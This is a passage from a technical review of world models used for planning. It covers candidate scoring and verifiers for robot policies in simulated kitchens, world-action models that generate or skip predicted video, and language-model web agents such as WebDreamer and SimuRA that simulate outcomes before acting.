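World-in-World directly compares two ways of scoring plans on the photograph task. Zhang and colleagues replaced the vision-language judge with a simple rule that chooses the plan whose predicted view is closest to the photograph, as measured by a network trained on visual similarity. Success rose from 43.1% to 47.9% with one world model and from 45.1% to 48.6% with another. These gains were only seven and five episodes out of 144, but the routes also became clearly shorter. When a goal image exists, a vision-language judge may be unnecessary.

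### What a perfect choice would add

None of these experiments shows how much better scoring of the same candidates could have improved the results. Yuan and colleagues measured this for Cosmos Policy in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks. They used the released model without the refinement on recorded attempts that its planning mode depends on. The model predicts 32 actions at a time, and the robot normally executes 16 before the model predicts again.

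In the first test, the policy ran complete episodes from 720 scenes. It succeeded in 64.3% of the scenes on its first attempt, and in 77.4% at least once in 16 attempts with different random seeds. Chance variation in its actions therefore affects whether it succeeds, but this doesn't show that any single decision matters.

To test single decisions, the researchers returned the simulator to 48 recorded states from four tasks. In each state they sampled 16 candidates, executed each one, and then let the policy finish the task. Choosing at random would have succeeded 68.9% of the time. A perfect selector, which picks a successful candidate whenever there is one, would have reached 79.2%.

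Only six states contained both successes and failures. In 32 others every candidate succeeded, and in the remaining ten every candidate failed. If $M$ is the set of mixed states, $N$ is the total number of states and $q_t$ is the share of successful candidates in state $t$, the most that selection can gain over random choice is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t \in M}(1-q_t).$$

On average, 17.7% of the candidates in the mixed states succeeded. The possible gain is therefore $6/48 \times 0.823$, or 10.3 percentage points, and it comes entirely from the one in eight decisions made in mixed states.

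The researchers scored these candidates in three ways: by Cosmos Policy's own value estimate, by the similarity of the predicted image to the current one, and by a vision-language model's judgement of whether the task had progressed. They then repeated the experiment with 64 new states, each from a different episode, spread across early, middle and late stages. This time the robot executed all 32 actions, so the predicted image showed the scene at the end of the chunk.

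| How the candidate is chosen | Success, 48 states | Success, 64 states |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.9% | 50.2% |
| Learned value | 66.7% | 51.6% |
| Similarity to the current image | 68.8% | 50.0% |
| Vision-language judge | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Perfect selector | 79.2% | 59.4% |

No score beat random choice in the first experiment. In the six mixed states, the value estimate and the vision-language judge never chose a successful candidate, and image similarity chose one once. Random choice would average 1.06 successes in those states, so the scores were not clearly worse than chance either. In the second experiment, 13 states were mixed and learned value was slightly ahead. When the researchers broke ties at random, its result fell to 50.3% and the lead almost disappeared.

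The size of the missed gain is uncertain because five of the six mixed states in the first experiment came from the task of turning off a stove, and four of those five came from a single episode. Without that episode, the possible gain falls from 10.3 points to 4.0.

The perfect selector also has an advantage that no real score could have. Yuan and colleagues ran each candidate to the end of the task once, with a fixed sequence of random seeds. Some candidates may have succeeded because of lucky sampling later in the episode, and the perfect selector gets credit for them. Running each candidate several times with different seeds would separate good choices from lucky ones.

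Choosing more varied movements didn't help. From a pool of 32 candidates, the researchers selected sets of four or eight whose actions were as far apart as possible. A perfect selector did no better with these sets than with the first four or eight samples. Varied movements can still all fail, as when a robot reaches for a stove knob along many different paths and misses it every time.

The predictions may be part of the problem. For the same decision, the predicted images differed by only 0.6% in average pixel error, and the value estimates typically differed by about 0.002. Small differences can still matter, so these figures don't prove that the predictions were uninformative. Testing that would require comparing the predicted images with real ones for the same actions, but the real images were not saved.

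In a full control test, the planner chose among four candidates at every decision, with 50 trials on each of 24 tasks. Running a single sample from the policy succeeded in 65.9% of trials, and choosing by learned value succeeded in 66.8%. The uncertainty range for this 0.9-point difference runs from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.2. The other 16 scores in the main comparison, which covered image sharpness, motion, physical plausibility and task progress, gave success rates between 64.3% and 66.7%. For two of the vision-language scores, all four candidates tied at 60% and 79% of decisions, and the planner then took the first one.

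### Checking whether a future is believable

Several 2026 studies report gains from verifiers, which check whether a predicted future is consistent instead of estimating how good it is. The reasoning is that an inconsistent prediction may mean that the action is bad, or at least that the model can't predict its outcome.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, first compared predicted futures with what happened after the robot acted. In most tasks, predictions were more accurate in successful episodes. Because a planner can't measure this accuracy before acting, they scored candidates by agreement instead. The planner combines the predicted futures into a consensus and picks the candidate whose predicted future is closest to it. On RoboCasa, this added 0.7 percentage points to a success rate of 66.6%. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of two-armed tasks, success rose by 2.8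 points to 93.0%.

Predictions can also be accurate when the robot fails. If it stalls, the scene stops changing and becomes easy to predict, which Ruan and colleagues call "background collapse". In tasks such as turning on a tap, failed episodes could look more consistent than successful ones.

*Test-Time Scaling for World Action Models via Zero-Shot Geometric Verification* (Zhao, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses geometry to rank candidates from robot models that predict the views from a fixed camera and a wrist camera. A separate network estimates depth from both images, and the planner picks the candidate whose two views agree best on the shape of the scene. With eight candidates, this improved success rates by 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points in all five combinations of model and benchmark tested.

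Another method, ACID (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026), uses inverse dynamics to infer an action from the observations before and after it. If the inferred action doesn't match the candidate, the predicted future probably doesn't follow from that candidate. Yuan and colleagues list ACID among the methods with reported improvements.

Three of the studies tested Cosmos Policy on RoboCasa, so their results can be set side by side:

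| Study | Score | Candidates | Single sample | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Learned value | 4 | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Learned value | 4 | 66.3% | 65.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Learned value | 8 | 66.3% | 66.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Geometry | 4 | 66.3% | 66.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Geometry | 8 | 66.3% | 68.4% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Consensus, reimplemented | 8 | 66.3% | 67.1% |
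| Ruan and colleagues | Consensus | Not compared here | 66.6% | 67.3% |

These results are compatible, since both studies of learned value found little or no benefit from it, and with four candidates no score gained even one percentage point. At a success rate near 66%, the difference between two independent sets of 1,200 trials has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so most of the gains are too small to distinguish from chance. The strongest evidence of a real effect is for the geometric score with eight candidates, which gained 2.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 7.3). Yuan and colleagues did not test this score or the other two verifiers on their recorded states.

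Verifiers can also lower success. When Zhao and colleagues reimplemented the consensus method, it helped in two settings and hurt in two, lowering success on RoboCasa from 80.8% to 77.4% with a different robot model. Their own geometric score reduced that model's success on doors and drawers from 96.7% to 92.1%. The policy already did very well on those tasks, so a noisy score had more chances to replace a good action than to correct a bad one.

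When the score is noisy, adding candidates also adds chances for error. Zhao and colleagues looked for cases where the selected future was almost identical to another candidate's but had a much better score, which suggests a scoring error. Such cases rose from 7% of selections with two candidates to 12% with eight and 32% with sixteen. On RoboCasa with Cosmos Policy, the success rate was 68.4% with eight candidates and 68.2% with sixteen.

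The much larger gains in other experiments came under different conditions. Generative Predictive Control learned from random movements, and Cosmos Policy's planning model learned from hundreds of real attempts. In navigation, a wrong turn changes the whole view. The RoboCasa studies used a model that was trained almost entirely on demonstrations and had to distinguish actions that look nearly the same. Refining that model on failed attempts and repeating the 48-state experiment would show whether its training data limits selection.

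## Generating a future before choosing an action

The robot planners described so far compare several possible futures. Most world-action models generate only one and derive the robot's actions from it. This takes less computation than a search, but a video generator is slow even when it runs once per decision. In 2026, researchers began to dispute whether a robot has to generate the future at all, or whether learning to predict video during training provides most of the benefit.

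### From a predicted video to an action

Let $o$ be the robot's observation, $l$ the instruction, $v$ a video of the next few seconds and $a$ an action chunk. A world-action model splits the choice of action into two parts:

$$p(a \mid o,l) = \int p(v \mid o,l)\, p(a \mid o,l,v)\, dv.$$

The first factor gives the probability of each future, and the second gives the actions that would produce it. The integral covers every possible future, but in practice the model samples one video and acts on it.

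Suppose a robot is told to put a cup on a shelf. The model generates frames of the gripper closing around the cup and lifting it, then works out the joint movements that match. To generate the frames, it can build on a video generator trained on huge amounts of web video. Matching joint movements to the frames should be fairly easy to learn, since the video already shows where the gripper goes.

There are two main designs. Both use denoising, which starts from random noise and removes it over several passes through the network. In the video-first design, the generator finishes its video, and an inverse dynamics model then infers the actions from it. In the joint design, the system denoises the video and actions together, so the actions can depend on a half-finished video.

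### Whether this counts as planning

The first factor predicts what the scene will look like if the robot does what people did in similar recordings. It doesn't take an action as input, whereas a planner's model predicts the result of any candidate action. In principle, a joint model can also predict the result of a given action, because the joint probabilities of videos and actions determine which videos are likely given that action, but the robot doesn't normally use it that way.

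A world-action model forms a plan and acts on it without the evaluation that Bush and colleagues required when they looked for planning inside a Sokoban network. It acts on the first future it generates even if that future is bad, so it is closer to a reactive policy with an extra step than to a search.

### DreamZero

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge et al., 2026) introduced DreamZero, a joint model that NVIDIA built from a video generator with 14 billion parameters. On a two-armed robot, each action chunk lasts 1.6 seconds. After the robot carries out a chunk, real camera images replace the generated frames in the model's memory, so errors in one video don't carry over into the next. With heavy optimisation, the system produces about seven chunks a second.

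The researchers trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of varied recordings from the two-armed robot and tested it in new places with new objects. On ten tasks seen in training, it completed 62.2% of the work on average, compared with 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model. On ten tasks not seen in training, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, the figures were 39.5% and 16.3%. Each set of tasks had 80 trials per model. The competing models had first trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots, then on the same recordings as DreamZero.

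Most of DreamZero's failures began when the model generated a wrong video, which the robot then followed closely. Ye and colleagues conclude that better video models would directly improve robot performance. Failures can also arise after the video is generated, such as the failed grasps and blocked movements that Ruan and colleagues observed with other world-action models.

Unlike its competitors, DreamZero also learned from video during training, so these results don't show that it needs to generate video when it acts. Few benchmarks help answer such questions; Jena and colleagues found that only 11 of their 160 explicitly compare world-model policies with direct ones.

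Ye and colleagues trained a faster version of DreamZero to produce clean actions while the video was still mostly noise. This cut the number of denoising passes from four to one, and they report minimal loss of performance.

### Learning from video without generating it

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated the two possible benefits. Its model learns to predict video and actions together, but the part that produces actions has no access to the future frames. When the robot acts, the model omits those frames. The video network processes the current image once, and a smaller network turns the result into actions.

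They compared this model with a joint version, a video-first version, and a version that never learned to predict video. All four started from Wan2.2, a pretrained video generator with five billion parameters. The tests covered RoboTwin's 50 tasks and LIBERO's 40 simulated single-arm tasks.

| Version | Future generated when acting | RoboTwin | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | No | 91.8% | 97.6% |
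| Joint | With the actions | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first | Before the actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| No video training | No | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing video prediction from training lowered scores by 8.0 points on RoboTwin and 4.1 on LIBERO, while skipping it at test time made little difference. On a real towel-folding task, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time, while the other three performed similarly to one another. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds per action chunk, and the video-first version took 810.

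The RoboTwin averages are fairly precise because they come from 100 trials per task in each of two settings, but results vary widely between tasks. Fast-WAM pressed a stapler successfully in about 94% of trials, compared with 51% and 54% for the other two versions with video training. It put a can in a basket in 70% of trials, about twice as often as they did. These two tasks account for all of Fast-WAM's lead. Both versions that generate the future did better than Fast-WAM at moving a stapler onto a pad.

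The larger limitation is that the tests resembled the training data. Before being tested on RoboTwin's randomised scenes, the models had trained on 25,000 demonstrations in randomised scenes. Scores on LIBERO were already close to the maximum, which left little room for differences to appear. The comparison shows that a robot can skip generating a future on familiar tasks, but not whether it can do so on the unfamiliar tasks that made world-action models attractive.

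### What happens on unfamiliar tasks

In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) compared Fast-WAM with a video-first model on tasks and scenes unlike those in training. In one comparison, they trained on LIBERO and tested on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction or the task itself. In the other, they trained on DROID's recordings of real robots and tested in new environments.

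| Test | Trials per model | Fast-WAM | Video first |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar tasks | 2,000 | 96.9% | 97.9% |
| LIBERO-PRO | 8,000 | 44.5% | 51.6% |
| DROID, simulation | 120 | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| DROID, real robot | 60 | 13.3% | 80.0% |

In the LIBERO rows, each model's video and action networks were trained jointly. When Kapoor and colleagues instead trained the video network first and froze it, the gap on LIBERO-PRO shrank, with success rates of 51.3% against 54.4%. Training on a narrow set of actions had apparently damaged what the video network had learned, and the damage was greater in Fast-WAM. When objects were moved, even the versions with frozen video networks succeeded only about one time in ten.

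On the real robot, Fast-WAM put at least one block in a bowl in 80% of trials but never all three, while the video-first model placed all three in 85%. Fast-WAM also tended to handle the wrong objects, sometimes after missing its first grasp.

The gaps are too large to be due to chance, but they come from only three simulated tasks and three real-robot tasks, so their size may differ on other tasks. The training schedules also differed. The main Fast-WAM model's two networks were trained together for 200,000 steps, while the video-first model's were trained one after the other for 100,000 steps each. This probably doesn't explain the gaps, because a version of Fast-WAM with the same frozen video network as the video-first model did even worse in simulation, at 1.7%.

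A difference in guidance may explain part of the gap, and it is harder to dismiss. Guidance strengthens the effect of an instruction by comparing the model's predictions with and without it and exaggerating the difference. The video-first model used strong guidance on DROID, while Fast-WAM, which has no equivalent setting, often ignored the instruction. The gap was much smaller on LIBERO-PRO, where all the models used the same inference settings, but those tasks also differed less from training.

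*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with the same architecture, data and training budget. They differ only in whether the action network can read the future frames.

| Test | Future skipped | Future generated |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, familiar tasks | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| Changed cameras, lighting, layout and other conditions | 53.8% | 67.7% |
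| Ten demonstrations per task instead of 40 to 50 | 88.5% | 97.0% |
| Tasks left out of training | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| The same, with video of those tasks but no actions | 5.9% | 69.9% |

The last row shows most clearly what the future frames do. The video network learned what should happen in the new tasks from videos of them, and the action network could already produce similar movements. A model that uses the predicted future to choose actions can combine the two. Fast-WAM has no direct way to do this, so the extra video barely helped.

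These results are compatible with Fast-WAM's original ones, since all three teams found a near-tie on familiar tasks. *Faster-WAM* (2026) also concludes that an action network needs representations of the future when conditions differ from training. There is less evidence from systems other than robot arms. In a driving system from *The DAWN of World-Action Interactive Models* (2026), preventing the predicted world from influencing the actions lowered the driving score from 87.9 to 81.6.

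### Noise in place of the future

But generating the video may be unnecessary. Zhou, Ni and colleagues stopped the denoising early in their model that generates the future, without retraining it. After one of the ten passes, the video network has processed only the current image, the instruction and pure noise in place of the future frames. In four tests on one part of LIBERO, the model with one pass still scored 8 to 90 points higher than the model that skips the future. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points.

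Zhou, Ni and colleagues then built Simple-WAM, which always stops after one pass and is trained on pure noise in half of its examples. Under changed conditions it succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 67.7% for the model that generates a full video. They suggest that an unfamiliar camera view or a noisy image corrupts a generated video, while pure noise contains nothing to corrupt. Simple-WAM took only slightly longer per decision than the model that generates no future.

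The noise matters because the video network learned to turn noise into video. Replacing the noise with zeros or learned placeholder values reduced success on held-out tasks from 97% to about 10%.

What the network computes in that first pass follows from how it learned. During training, it receives a mixture of a real future $x$ and noise $\varepsilon$,

$$z_\tau = (1-\tau)x + \tau\varepsilon,$$

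and learns to predict $\varepsilon - x$. At $\tau = 1$ the mixture is pure noise and reveals nothing about $x$. The prediction with the lowest squared error is then $\varepsilon - \mathbb{E}[x \mid o,l]$. Subtracting this from the noise leaves $\mathbb{E}[x \mid o,l]$, the average of all the futures that might follow, whichever noise the model started from.

An average of the possible futures is useful when they are similar. But if half the demonstrations reach around an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average shows a faint arm on each side and doesn't show which way to go. The network's internal activations may contain more information than its output, but its training doesn't require them to.

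Greater variation in behaviour may explain why one pass over noise worked in LIBERO but failed on DROID. Kapoor and colleagues trained an action network on such a pass, with fresh noise for each example. It matched the video-first model on LIBERO-PRO but succeeded in less than 3% of DROID simulation trials. The pixel error between videos generated from random noise and the demonstrated videos was more than ten times as large on DROID as on LIBERO. Pixel error is a crude measure of how much behaviour varies, but this difference is consistent with the explanation.

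In *Foresight Without Seeing*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gained less from noise alone, even on LIBERO tasks. Their model, ForeWAM, also runs the video network once with noise in the future positions. Under the same kinds of changed conditions that Zhou, Ni and colleagues used, this raised success from 53.6% to 58.5%. Adding a second training signal, a compact description of how the scene changed in each demonstration, raised it to 76.7%. The description alone reached 54.8%. ForeWAM is much smaller than Simple-WAM, which may be one reason it needed the second signal.

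In small tests on a real arm, with ten trials on each of four familiar tasks, ForeWAM averaged 92.5% and Fast-WAM 50.0%. When the researchers altered the objects in two of the tasks, ForeWAM fell to 40.0% and Fast-WAM to 10.0%, while a vision-language-action model with extensive robot pretraining reached 60.0%. Looking ahead in this way evidently doesn't replace extensive pretraining on robots.

Zhou, Ni and colleagues also list RIFT (August 2026) as an effort to make these models more efficient. Its paper's title, *Keep the future, drop the rollout*, describes much the same approach.

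### One pass that picks out one future

Kapoor and colleagues designed iWAM for varied data such as DROID's, where an average future isn't informative enough. iWAM relies on the fact that, in this kind of video generator, the observation, instruction and noise vector together determine the future that full denoising produces. An ordinary generator needs many passes to compute that future.

iWAM's video network learns to cover the whole distance in one step, in either direction. If $u_{1\to0}$ is the average direction of travel from noise to video and $u_{0\to1}$ the average in reverse, then

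$$x = z_1 - u_{1\to0}(z_1), \qquad z_1 = x + u_{0\to1}(x).$$

To learn large steps, the network repeatedly practises matching the result of two smaller ones.

iWAM needs the reverse direction, from video to noise, to train the action network. If a demonstration goes left around an obstacle, random noise might correspond to a future that goes right, and the action network would then learn to go left from information about going right. iWAM avoids this by converting the demonstrated video back into its corresponding noise. It then runs the video network forwards once from that noise and trains the action network to predict the demonstrated actions from the video network's internal activations. At test time there is no demonstration, so iWAM draws random noise, runs the video network once and produces the actions.

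The generated future had to match the demonstration. When Kapoor and colleagues trained an action network on complete videos generated from random noise, it fitted the DROID data almost as badly as the network that got a single ordinary pass. The extra computation helped little because the videos didn't match the demonstrated actions.

iWAM succeeded in 93.3% of the DROID simulation trials, close to the video-first model's 96.7%. On the real robot, a version with a faster action network succeeded in 51 of 60 trials, against 48 for the video-first model and 8 for Fast-WAM. This version took about a sixth as long per decision as the video-first model when both used two steps to produce their actions. On LIBERO-PRO, iWAM did no better than the simpler method with random noise, as one would expect if the futures there are all much alike.

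These results suggest that the action network needs information about the target future, but not a finished image of it. *Latent Action as Intention Enables Efficient Future Imagination for World Action Models* (2026) takes this further with a model that generates compact descriptions of the coming change alongside the actions, without generating future images. The model matches the performance of joint models at lower latency.

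Alternatively, models that don't generate the future may already contain much of the necessary information without using it. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports that the video networks in such models encode predictions, but in directions that have little effect on the action network. Adding a component that passes these predictions to the action network made such a model perform better than ones that generate future frames. Fast-WAM's poor results on unfamiliar tasks may therefore be partly due to a poor connection between its two networks.

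*Utility-WAM* (2026) found that generating a future can also make actions worse in steps that require precision, and uses a learned gate to decide where to generate one. *Bind-WAM* (2026) generates a future only when the model is uncertain which object the instruction refers to.

iWAM could also become part of a planner that does compare futures. Since each noise vector stands for a different future, Kapoor and colleagues propose drawing several, estimating the value of each with one pass, and acting on the best. They have not tested this. It would make candidates much cheaper, but the value estimates would still have to tell good futures from bad ones, which Cosmos Policy's estimates failed to do in the RoboCasa kitchen.

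## Language-model agents that simulate before acting

An agent that works in a web browser can often plan by describing the result of an action in a sentence, whereas a robot's planner has to predict how objects will move. For example, to judge whether clicking "Sort by price" would help, the agent only needs to predict that the same laptops will appear, cheapest first. Large language models have learned a lot about websites, commands and household objects from their training text, so researchers use them as world models, often without further training.

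The simulator can be just a prompted language model. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025), the prompt contains a description of the environment, facts about it, the current observation, the recent history and one proposed action. The model predicts the next observation, the reward and whether the episode has ended.

RAP (Reasoning via Planning), which Hao and colleagues published in 2023, was an early planner of this kind. In a block-stacking puzzle, each state is a written description of where the blocks are. A language model proposes a few moves, predicts the description that would follow each one, and helps rate the moves. RAP completes a Monte Carlo tree search over these descriptions before moving any blocks.

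Early language models were weak simulators. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (2024) tested GPT-4 on state changes in text games. When an action changed something non-trivial, GPT-4 predicted the new state correctly at most 59.9% of the time. If errors at different steps are independent, a ten-step rollout at that rate is fully correct less than 1% of the time. GPT-4 struggled most with changes that the player's action didn't directly cause and changes that required arithmetic or scientific knowledge.

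A language model can also write a simulator instead of acting as one. WorldCoder, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), generates Python code for the effects of actions and the rewards. *TESS* (2026) applies the idea to a simulated household with a few dozen types of action. Opening a fridge has much the same effect as opening a cabinet, so the language model writes one function for "open" and the planner reuses it. The functions run quickly and people can inspect them, but they cover only the effects that the model wrote into them.

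### WebDreamer, step by step

The best-known web planner is WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built around GPT-4o. Suppose the agent is looking for a disk drive in an online shop:

1. GPT-4o looks at the page and proposes several actions, such as clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" or typing "Disk" into the search box. It then reviews the list and drops irrelevant actions.
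2. For each remaining action, a language model describes how the page would change. It leaves out whatever would stay the same.
3. GPT-4o rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). WebDreamer averages several ratings, so six of "complete" and four of "on track" would give 0.8.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

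If $o_t$ is the current page, the rule is

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\ \text{score}(\text{sim}(o_t, a)).$$

WebDreamer uses best-of-K selection inside a model predictive control loop, with text in place of latent states. It can also look further ahead by having the language model propose a next action on the imagined page.

Gu and colleagues compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent on three benchmarks. VisualWebArena has 233 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites, while the other two use live sites. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed.

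| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web (100 tasks) | Mind2Web-Live (104 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as simulator | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer, Qwen2-VL-7B as simulator | 17.2% | 31.0% | 19.2% |
| WebDreamer, Dreamer-7B as simulator | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |
| Tree search on the real pages | 26.2% | Not feasible | Not feasible |

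WebDreamer with GPT-4o did better than the reactive agent on all three benchmarks, though on the two that use live sites the difference was only eleven tasks and five tasks respectively. Dreamer-7B is a version of Qwen2-VL-7B trained on 3.1 million web interactions, each with a description of what had changed on the page. This training brought the small model close to GPT-4o as a simulator.

On Online-Mind2Web, WebDreamer did best with a horizon of one step, and its advantage shrank at two and three. The language model tended to propose useful-sounding actions that weren't available on the imagined page, such as clicking a filter that the prediction didn't include. After a few such steps, every plan seemed to be going well, and the scores no longer separated good plans from bad ones.

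### Actions that can't be undone

The tree-search agent in the table explores by clicking. When a path looks poor, it resets its copy of the website and repeats its earlier actions to return to a more promising page. An agent can't reset a live shop, and going back a page doesn't reverse an order it has submitted, an account it has created or a privacy setting it has changed.

A simulator lets the agent predict what clicking "Place order" would do without actually placing an order. It is also faster than tree search. On the shopping tasks, WebDreamer took 179 seconds on average, compared with 786 for tree search and 88 for the reactive agent. Tree search still completed slightly more tasks on VisualWebArena, as one might expect, since it uses the real result of each action. Gu and colleagues could not run tree search on the live sites, so there is no comparison between the two methods where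 irreversible actions matter most.

Whether simulation prevents harmful actions also depends on how the simulated outcomes are scored. WebDreamer rates progress on the task, so an action that finishes the task but also signs the user up for a newsletter could still receive the highest rating. The three benchmarks measure task success, so their results don't show how often simulation prevented a harmful action.

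*MCP-Cosmos* (2026) extends the idea to agents that call software tools. The agent simulates a series of tool calls, revises its plan using the imagined replies, and then executes the chosen sequence. This delays all real effects until the plan is complete, but a wrong imagined reply early on can cause errors in the rest of the plan.

### SimuRA and its matched baseline

*SIMURA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) separates what the agent intends to do from the browser commands that do it. One language-model module summarises the page, and the planner works with plain-language intentions such as "select the 'Cheapest' tab". The planner samples 20 proposals, merges duplicates, predicts the next page summary for each and rates every prediction 20 times. A final module turns the chosen intention into a browser command. The whole system ran on GPT-4o.

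The matched baseline kept all the other modules but acted on the first proposal, without simulating anything. The table also includes BrowsingAgent, an existing open-source web agent that reasons in text before each action.

| Test | BrowsingAgent | SimuRA without simulation | SimuRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlightQA: find a flight that meets 3 to 8 conditions (90 questions) | 0% | 14.4% | 32.2% |
| FanOutQA: combine facts from several pages (100 questions) | 17.0% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
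| WebArena: general tasks on copies of websites (100 tasks) | 12.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |

SimuRA's headline result on FlightQA, a rise from 0% to 32.2%, overstates the effect of planning. The baseline, BrowsingAgent, failed mostly because 93.3% of its runs ended in browser errors, which SimuRA's other modules fixed without simulation. A fairer comparison is within SimuRA, which scored 14.4% (13 questions) without simulation and 32.2% (29 questions) with it. Simulation also reduced the share of runs that ended because the agent kept repeating itself, from 44.4% to 18.9%.

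Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the predictions. SimuRA chooses among up to 20 proposals and uses far more computation, while its baseline takes the first proposal. A better control would have chosen among the same proposals without simulating them.

As a control for WebDreamer, Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had GPT-4o rate the proposed actions directly. On VisualWebArena's shopping tasks, this version did slightly better than the reactive agent but much worse than the full system. GPT-4o therefore seems to have benefited from describing each action's result before judging it, and not only from having several actions to choose from.

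### A separate simulation or more reasoning

Most current language models reason in text before they act, a process called chain-of-thought. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes this process from simulation. In chain-of-thought, the text before an action can contain anything, whereas a simulated plan has a fixed structure that starts with a description of the current state, then alternates between a proposed action and the state the model expects to follow.

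A language model can also predict and compare outcomes in its ordinary reasoning, for example by writing "clicking Electronics should list the hard drives, while Office Products probably has paper". A separate simulation call to the same model with the same information differs only in prompting and computation. It adds no knowledge of the website, but it makes sure that every option gets a prediction and a score, and it lets the agent average several samples.

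The difference is larger when the simulator has information or abilities that the agent lacks. Dreamer-7B, for example, was trained on millions of page changes. A simulator might also run code, look up what happened after similar actions, or generate images that a language model can't produce.

SR²AM (Deng et al., 2026) plans and simulates within a single model's reasoning. To test how much the structure of the plans matters, Deng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on examples of reasoning that included simulated plans, then trained another version on examples in which ordinary text replaced the alternating actions and states. Average accuracy across eleven benchmarks in mathematics, science, data tables and web research fell from 66.6% to 65.2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in 990 runs. Accuracy fell to 46.8% when they kept the structured plans but removed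 the free-form reasoning.

The evidence for a separate simulation step comes mostly from GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length unless prompted. When the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini replaced SimuRA's planner and did no explicit simulation, they answered only 1.1% and 3.3% of the FlightQA questions. This is weak evidence that reasoning models also need a simulation step, because they did worse than GPT-4o without simulation, which suggests that they fitted badly into the rest of the system. Deng and colleagues also found that SimuRA's planner got worse with newer versions of GPT-4o, so results like these depend on how each model responds to the prompts it is given.

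### Simulators that learn from their mistakes

A language model may know how kitchens work in general without knowing the rules of one simulated kitchen. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) introduces WorldEvolver, which learns these rules while the agent acts, without changing any model's weights.

In WorldEvolver, the agent drafts an action before taking it. The system finds the five most similar past actions and adds what happened after each to the simulator's prompt, and the simulator predicts the result of the draft. The agent sees the prediction only if the simulator assigned its words a high enough probability. It then keeps or changes the action and carries it out. WorldEvolver stores the real result and compares it with a prediction for that action. If the two differ, a language model writes a rule to prevent the same mistake,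 and later prompts include that rule.

With Google's Gemma-4-26B as the simulator, this raised the share of predictions that matched the next observation word for word from 3.6% to 52.9% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text, and from 0.4% to 51.6% on ScienceWorld, a set of simple science experiments. Much of this gain may come from learning the games' exact wording. A measure of similarity in meaning rose less, from 68 to 80 out of 100 on ALFWorld.

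The effect on completed tasks was much smaller. The researchers used ReAct prompting, which alternates reasoning and actions, and ReflAct prompting, which has the agent compare its situation with the goal. Each agent had five attempts at each task, and the task counted as completed if any attempt succeeded.

| Model | Prompting style | ALFWorld, no simulator | ALFWorld, WorldEvolver | ScienceWorld, no simulator | ScienceWorld, WorldEvolver |
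|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | ReAct | 23.9% | 26.1% | 44.4% | 52.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | ReflAct | 26.1% | 27.6% | 42.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | ReAct | 49.3% | 50.8% | 65.6% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | ReflAct | 50.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% | 63.3% |

Gemma did better with WorldEvolver in every case, by two or three tasks out of 134 on ALFWorld and seven out of 90 on ScienceWorld. GPT-5.4-mini did better in two cases and worse in two, and the confidence intervals with and without WorldEvolver overlapped in all four. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stronger model could already work out what most actions would do.

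Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better actions. Erasing WorldEvolver's memory before each new sequence of actions cut the share of its ScienceWorld predictions that exactly matched the outcome from 51.6% to 20.7%. In a similar test of planning, erasing the memory before each task lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point. The agent can often recover from a wrong prediction once it sees what happened, and in the planning test it still kept its memory across its five attempts at each task.

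However, poor predictions can hurt an agent's performance. Another method, which simulates several steps ahead, reduced GPT-5.4-mini's success rate on ALFWorld from 50.0% to 30.6% with the ReflAct prompts.

### Imagined camera views

Some situations are hard to simulate in words. From a single photograph, people can usually tell whether a chair would be on their left if they walked forward and turned around, but vision-language models often can't. *MindJourney* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave such models a video generator that shows what a camera would see after it moved.

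MindJourney starts from a photograph and generates views for short moves forward and turns to either side. The vision-language model rates each view on how much it helps answer a question about the scene and, separately, on whether to explore further from there. The search continues from the most promising views for up to three rounds. The model then answers using the photograph and the most helpful views. The imagined movements serve as evidence for the answer, since the model doesn't choose a real-world action.

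In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Yang and colleagues report an average gain of 7.7% on SAT, a benchmark of spatial questions. Another version gives 8.1 percentage points on SAT's 150 questions about real images. GPT-4.1's score rose from 67.3% to 82.6%. o1's score rose from 74.6% to 84.7% with the team's own video generator, but only to 77.3% with a publicly available one. Since o1 already reasons at length, its gain suggests that the generated views contain information that more reasoning in text doesn't supply.

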